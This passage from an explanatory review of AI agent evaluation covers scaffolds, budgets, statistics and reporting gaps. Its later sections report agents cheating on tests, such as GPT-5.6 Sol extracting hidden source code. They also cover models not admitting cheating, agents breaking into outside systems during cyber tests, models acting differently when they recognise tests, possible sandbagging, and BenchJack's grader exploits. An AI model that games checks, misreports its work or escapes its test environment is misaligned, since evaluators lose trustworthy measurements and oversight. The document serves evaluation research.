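A larger gap is that METR tested agents working alone, while researchers mostly use them as tools. In principle, a person who knew when to use an agent could do better than either alone. OpenAI's staff appear to think they gain a lot from agents. In separate questions about what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months, their median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. These are opinions, and METR's earlier work found that people with AI help sometimes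 did worse than people without it. METR thinks a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

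## How tools, budgets and repeated attempts change a score

An agent's expenditure horizon and its ordinary test scores both depend on how evaluators set the agent up. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Both figures can be correct, because each measures the model together with a scaffold, a budget and a number of attempts.

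### How METR looks for a model's best performance

METR tries out scaffolds on a development set of tasks and scores the agent on a separate test set. Scoring the agent on the tasks used for tuning might reward prompts that help only with those tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the tuning helped mainly with the development tasks.

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) treats failures differently depending on how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has a simple cause unrelated to the model's underlying ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a wrong token limit that stops the run early, or a refusal to do the task. Evaluators can fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They leave a failure in the results if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical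 concept.

Some failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix would cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks. METR allows evaluators to treat such failures as spurious, or to work on them in the development set and accept any that remain in the test set.

These rules are generous because METR wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. Users of a released model will try many prompts, and a thief could retrain a stolen one. The rules also make it harder for a developer to hide an ability by training a model to fail particular tasks. But the rules give evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR asks for a written reason for every failure, which outsiders can check against the transcripts. In 2024, METR described the guidelines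 as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. METR still repairs spurious failures and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. The scores differ mainly because of what the agent could remember. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter also condenses the earlier parts, which OpenAI calls compaction.

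The table shows ARC Prize's results at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

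The adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every setting, so higher spending does not explain its higher score. Even with no reasoning, it beat the Standard harness's best score by 34 points. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, maximum and high, but the gap is still 36 points when both use maximum effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing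 that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the explanation.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, since every model works under the same conditions. It also measures how well a model decides what to write down. The adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%, which is still a large gain over Sol, but using the 99.9% credits the new model with an improvement that came from the harness.

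### How much the scaffold matters on other tests

METR found no such effect on its time horizons. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two companies' coding scaffolds with the general ones METR normally uses. ReAct, one of the general scaffolds, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

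METR recalculated the horizons on many resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance would give. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. To check whether agents were running out of their token budget, METR plotted how scores grew as agents used more tokens. The curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

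One reason may be that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR also thinks better prompts in its versions of the two scaffolds could have moderately improved the results.

The finding doesn't hold on every test. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public SWE-bench results for models entered with at least two scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst results. Repeat entries with the same model and the same named scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points, so chance and gradual changes to the software explain part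 of that gap. The teams behind the entries also differed in skill and effort, so these data can't show how much of the gap the scaffolds caused.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which three open-weight models each attempted the same 642 tasks with three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. If about half of the runs succeeded, these shares would correspond to typical differences of about 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds. The scaffold affected token use more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

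Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, since scores there differed by more than 35 points for Astra, a much newer model. This is probably because coding scaffolds all let an agent read files and run programs, whereas the Standard harness did not provide a full memory of earlier reasoning, which the games require.

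Scaffolds can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a web browsing test, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. The paper recommends trying several scaffolds when comparing models. A customer who has already chosen a product needs only that product's score.

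### Budgets and the Erdős problems

A budget can limit tokens, turns, time or money, and each choice favours different models. Lee and Brumley limited turns in ExploitBench, arguing that a cost limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, the number of turns varied about eightfold between models. A turn limit is also biased, because some models can do much more reasoning per turn than others.

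Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of mathematical research made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. The agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

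Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI does not treat five as a score, because the number of attempts differed between problems and the conditions varied. The other models did not get the same extra attempts.

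The further attempts solved only three more problems and cost roughly $67,000 for each, compared with about $10,000 per solved problem in the benchmark run. Every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test would not have produced them. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI's fixed budget allowed more spending than planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405, but they could not correct for the agent's behaviour. Astra had access to its remaining budget and paced its work as though it had nearly twice as much money, so it might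 have worked differently with an accurate figure.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The 17 include solutions found by any method and at any cost, so they can't be compared with Astra's two, but they do show that the benchmark result was far below what was possible.

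### One success in several tries, or success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs of the same task. Its average success rate is 30%, but many users need to know something else. One measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. If the agent had *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are 252 possible sets of five runs from the ten, and 21 of those sets contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

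The all-k-succeed rate is the chance that every one of *k* tries succeeds:

all-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The ten runs form 45 pairs, and in three of those pairs both runs succeeded. The estimated chance of two successes in two tries is 3/45, or about 7%.

If the true success rate were exactly 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts would be 0.3², or 9%. These differ from the estimates because ten runs only roughly indicate the true rate. Evaluators who put an estimated rate into these simpler formulas would on average understate pass@k and overstate the all-k rate. The formulas based on counting combinations are correct on average, though a single estimate from ten runs can still be far off.

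Pass@k suits an attacker who needs to break in only once, as long as failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed. If the first failure alerts a security team, the attacker may not get another try. Pass@k also suits mathematicians who use Lean, because the checker identifies the valid proof. Without such a check, someone has to work out which answer is right.

A business that lets an agent process refunds needs every run to work, so the all-k rate is more useful for that business. As in the chain model from the section on planning, even an agent that gets 99% of refunds right will probably make at least one mistake in 100 refunds.

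An average over many tasks can hide this difference. One agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving each task on any try. Both average 50%. With five tries per task, the first agent still solves 50% of the tasks, while the second solves about 97% at least once. But the second solves only about 3% of the tasks on all five tries, compared with 50% for the first.

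### Too few runs and too few tasks

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs. If *p* is the observed success rate in *n* runs and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Observed rate | Approximate 95% interval |
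|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

The first two results come from the earlier and later versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The third result is GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. An agent with a true success rate of 76% would succeed 12 times in a row about 4% of the time, so 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that an agent always succeeds.

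Repeating a test can change its result even when nothing else changes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The largest difference between scaffolds in the same experiment was four tasks, so chance could explain much of it.

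The intervals in the table cover only the variation between runs of a single task. The score on a task suite has a second source of error, because the tasks are a small sample of all the tasks the evaluators could have chosen. Suppose an agent always solves a third of such tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, so that its true average is 50%. The table shows the standard error of its score with different numbers of tasks and runs.

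| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 9.7 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 9.1 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.6 |

More runs give a more precise estimate of how the agent does on these 20 tasks, but the 20 may be unusually easy or hard for it, and only adding new tasks reduces that error. The tasks also need to be reasonably independent of each other. For example, seven of the Erdős problems concern the same type of number set, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a single new insight could conceivably solve all seven.

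Extra runs are more useful when the aim is only to measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. In the example, going from one run to four would halve the standard error of the agent's score on those 20 tasks, from 6.5 to 3.2 points. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation warns that common analyses conflate different notions of performance and can misstate the uncertainty. An alternative that NIST tested on 22 models and three benchmarks estimates accuracy beyond the tasks in the test, the difficulty of each task, and how much of the variation comes from each source.

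### What a report has to state

Another group can repeat an evaluation only if the report describes the setup in enough detail.

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name, the date of the test and the reasoning setting |
| Scaffold | Its version, prompts and tools, and how it handles long conversations |
| Budget | The limit on tokens, turns, time or money, and how many runs reached it |
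| Attempts | The number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, pass@k or an all-k rate |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off, and how often the model refused |
| Cost | The total, including failed runs, and the cost per solved task |

The software in the test environment can also affect a score. In the scaffold comparison on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds supplied a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's copy, and the grader then crashed. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) recommends publishing a digest, a code that identifies the exact version of the environment. None of the eight agent benchmark papers it examined reported the cost of running the models. Eight papers is a very small sample, and some newer evaluations, including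 ExploitBench and ARC-AGI-3, do publish costs.

Larger reviews also find that reports leave out basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside groups' reports included 16.6% of the required settings and the developers' reports included none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually can't compare one party's result with another's. The database may have missed some settings that developers published elsewhere, but readers would also have trouble finding them.

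In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) reviewed academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test date, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best available on Epoch AI's index, more than 40% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That figure relies partly on estimated test dates, and the gap was 3.5 points among papers that gave a date. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for journals and funders to require.

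Official guidance on evaluating agents is still incomplete. The International Network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to other documents, including METR's protocol and a draft by NIST. The NIST draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. Its recommendations are voluntary, and NIST took public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

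In its guidelines, METR recommends that evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why the agent failed. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing that declaration later by having another team try to raise the score.

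## Memorised answers, cheating and models that recognise tests

METR asks evaluators to explain every failed run, but a successful run can also misrepresent what a model can do. The model may have memorised the answer, found it online or exploited the grader. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would in real use, or fail on purpose.

### How answers leak

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including published test questions and their solutions. When training data contains this material, it is called contamination. Capture-the-flag tasks are especially prone to contamination because competitors publish walkthroughs after a contest and the flag usually stays the same. A model that has memorised the flag can submit it without examining the program it was asked to attack.

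An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the run. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. The rest of the gain may have been legitimate, since human experts also look things up.

### Estimating how much has leaked

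One check for memorised answers is to ask a model for the answer without giving it what it needs to work it out. *Reveree* (2026) describes a test that gave models only a puzzle's description, without the program or any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of tasks from picoCTF, a competition for students, and at least four consecutive characters of it for 25.9%. GPT-5 also gave partial flags for 25.9%, but no complete ones. These percentages would fit a set of 27 tasks, which would mean Opus 4.7 gave two complete flags. No model gave a complete flag on NYU CTF Bench, another public suite.

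InterCode-CTF is an older suite of 100 picoCTF tasks. Shi and colleagues, citing Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, report that solutions had leaked to one frontier model at a rate of about 14%. They attribute this to the suite's age and its likely presence in training data.

If the figure means that the model knew the answers to 14 of the 100 tasks, the effect on its score depends on how many of the others it could solve. Suppose it solved all 14. If it solved 80 tasks in total, it solved 66 of the other 86, or 77%, so the leak added only about three percentage points to its score. If it solved 20 in total, it solved just 6 of the other 86, or 7%, and most of its score came from the leak.

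Another check is to tell the agent not to use what it remembers. In *CTFusion* (2026), researchers added such an instruction to the prompt for NYU CTF Bench. The number of tasks solved by two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. The researchers attribute much of the drop to contamination. However, a drop this small could be due to chance, and the instruction may have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

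*CTFusion* also compares old tasks with new ones. According to Milner and colleagues, agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of tasks from live competitions. This gap would be strong evidence of contamination if the two sets were equally hard, but the live tasks may have been harder. *Reveree* found no complete flags when testing the same suite, but that doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can have memorised how to solve a puzzle without memorising its flag.

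### Reading how the agent got the flag

Milner and colleagues checked the transcripts of individual runs for evidence that agents had found flags by exploiting the target. Six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 tasks from four public suites and recovered 1,056 flags. An AI judge identified where each flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target by then. It found evidence of a real exploit for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the suite. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed how some models ranked.

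Few of the other flags were clearly memorised. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of them and remembered nine. Nine is a minimum, because the method can't detect an agent that remembers a published solution and carries out its steps. The remaining unsupported flags came from outside sources or appeared in the target's output without a demonstrated attack, for instance because the agent could read them directly. This points to badly designed tasks as well as leaked answers.

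Simpler checks don't work well. A filter that looked for suspicious commands marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so the two rates were nearly the same. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or reveal an exposed flag, depending on what the agent already knows.

Agents also submit wrong flags. Eight of the 13 open-source attack systems that Peng and colleagues tested produced a wrong flag on at least one task, sometimes by mistaking a similar-looking string for the real one. The grader rejects a wrong flag, but an agent that treats the task as finished may stop early, so its score can understate its ability.

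### Private, fresh and generated tasks

Private tasks are the most obvious protection, but outsiders can't check them for flaws. They may not stay private either, because testing a hosted model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

Fresh tasks are those that appeared after a model's training data ended. Shi and colleagues point out that using them only delays the problem of memorised answers, because each new generation of models has more recent training data. Cybench's tasks date from 2022 to 2024, for example, so they could be in the training data of any model released in 2026. Live competitions have new tasks every time, but scores from different competitions aren't directly comparable.

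Evaluators can also generate tasks that have no published answer. For SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues kept the fuzzer's inputs secret, so a model that saw a program's source code in training still has to work out an input that reaches the target branch. The same process can produce more tasks when the old ones leak. But such tasks may measure only part of the job, as SWE-Test does, and Shi and colleagues warn that artificial tasks may lack the complexity of real software.

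### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a score even when no answers have leaked. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in several ways. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these runs.

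| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true because the model took a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

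Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, far too few to support an estimate of 71 or 270 hours.

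Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

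GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model cheats much less often, it could be more honest or it could have learned to avoid detection.

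### How often models cheat, and how evaluators find out

AISI measured cheating on capture-the-flag tasks in July 2026, with 475 runs for each of five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance could explain the differences between models with adjacent rates, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

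Some models searched for solutions online, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks how developers train their models has a substantial effect. The rates are minimums because AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases. They also include attempts that failed, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores.

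Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, less than half the time, models both described what they had done and called it wrong. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Some models wrote very little before the forbidden action, while others considered whether it was cheating and did it anyway. AISI therefore combines manual review with a language model that monitors the transcripts. AISI does not assume that the models intended to deceive anyone, and their intentions do not affect how a score should be corrected.

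### BenchJack's audit of agent benchmarks

Reading transcripts catches cheating only after it has happened. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that looks for weaknesses in a benchmark beforehand. A coding agent studies how the evaluation works and searches for eight types of flaw. It then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official evaluation and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

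BenchJack found a way to cheat on all ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested. It got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and the original OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, it could cheat on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

The audit found 219 flaws, but a few general ones caused most of the problems. In several benchmarks, the agent could interfere with the grader because both ran in the same environment. In others, the grader relied on information that the agent could change. SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in an environment that the agent's patch has modified, so a patch can change the reported results without fixing the bug.

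These results show that the benchmarks are easy to game, but not that the published scores are false. Still, a score inflated by cheating may look much like a legitimate one, and there is at least one known case. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. If it had failed those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%.

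Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it was run again. The number of gameable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because patching the code could not fix the flaws in their basic design.

Three rounds of attack and repair worked better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of gameable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could not find another exploit on those two, but a stronger model might. Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 questions for designers, including whether they have tried to cheat on their own test before releasing it.

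Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run its tests in a separate sandbox, which addresses the main flaw BenchJack found in the earlier version. A separate sandbox doesn't help when the scoring rule has a loophole. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known weaknesses. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

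### Do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. On 16 November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents investigated 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave.

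This is evidence that recent models can recognise an alignment test when they look into it. It doesn't show how often they do so without being asked, or whether they can tell a capability test from real work. A model could also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI sometimes replays real conversations with identifying details removed, but errors in the simulated tool responses can still reveal that it is a test.

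### Does recognition change what they do?

An OpenAI study published on 3 November compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

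All six models heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them. This may be because they misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they perhaps treated the warning as one of those instructions.

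The guesses may not have caused the whole difference, since the cases that misled the models could also have been harder. The test cases also matched the real cases only approximately. However, models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, an investigator examined the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the test, and a judge scored how strongly this awareness seemed to affect a choice. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect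 was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

The most direct evidence of an effect comes from a small experiment by peralice. In a honeypot that let the model take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence at the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This is good evidence that the sentence affected Fable 5.2 in that environment, because nothing else changed. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

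### Deliberate underperformance

None of these studies shows a model sandbagging on a capability test. OpenAI's study and the honeypot experiment both measured behaviour rather than capability. Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate could reduce its score on a test that rewards cheating, but the score would then measure its ability more accurately.

Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on tests of dangerous abilities. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report says a model could do this because people told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The report also says that models may be recognising tests more consistently than researchers believe.

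Evaluators could look for sandbagging with an experiment like peralice's, running the same capability tasks with and without a statement that the test measures a dangerous ability and comparing the success rates. They would need nearly 400 independent runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. Even then, a model that recognised the test without the statement might underperform in both conditions, and the comparison would not reveal the sandbagging.

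More realistic tests reduce that risk. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. Its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are still imperfect, so it intends to keep separate arguments for safety that don't all depend on test results. Sandbagging can only lower a score, so a high score is still evidence of ability. The doubt applies mainly to low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer might use the result to justify weaker safeguards.

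### When tests reach real systems

In 2026, agents in several cyber evaluations acted outside their intended environment. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, but METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

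AISI has since strengthened its security, and it gave the agents on Zero Energy no internet access. In September, METR described a monitor that checks each action and can block it. METR also described the evidence that the monitor works and the gaps that remain. Blocking makes a test safer but can change the result, because the evaluator no longer sees what the agent would have done next. If the monitor blocks a legitimate action, the agent may fail a task it could have completed. A score from a monitored test is easier to interpret if the evaluator reports how many actions the monitor blocked.

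## How well scores predict real work

Even when a model has neither memorised the answers nor cheated, its score comes from tasks that differ from most jobs. Lee describes one task in METR's suite that takes a human programmer about eight hours. The agent has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without changing what the program does. The instructions state the goal and the method, and a grader can time the result and check that it still works.

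At a trading firm, the same job might begin with a complaint that the tests take too long. A programmer would have to find out whether the program or the data was causing the delay, ask colleagues which features they still used, and decide whether the extra speed was worth making the code harder to maintain. Lee points out that such work is hard to score even when people do it.

Automatic grading is one cause of the difference. Kwa and colleagues, quoted by Witkin, explain that it restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements.

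Test scores can also overstate progress on real work because of how designers choose tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. Suppose a workplace has 100 kinds of task, and designers build a test from the 20 they expect models to learn soonest. If models learn 15 of those and none of the other 80, their score rises from zero to 75%, but they can do only 15 of the 100 kinds of task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR changed its task suite without rigid selection criteria, and stresses the need to define which tasks a suite should represent.

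### Training on answers that a program can check

Scores on automatically graded benchmarks could rise faster than usefulness at work, because these benchmarks resemble the problems used to train models. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to successful ones more likely. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in programming and mathematics, but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

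When METR assessed progress at Anthropic, it also cautioned that the company's index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae.

Factors other than ease of checking also matter. In its note, METR reports that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon in software corresponds to one to three minutes of screen work. Programs can check the outcome of many screen tasks too, and METR attributes the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. These comparisons date from before 2026, so the ratio may have changed.

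METR's note also mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the note doesn't explain why. The relationship between human time and difficulty in one suite may therefore not hold for a different collection of real jobs.

### METR's tests of judgement

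For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's researchers scored the AI evaluations that models had designed. METR designs evaluations itself, so the scorers know what a useful one looks like. But scoring takes experts' time, which limits how many designs they can examine.

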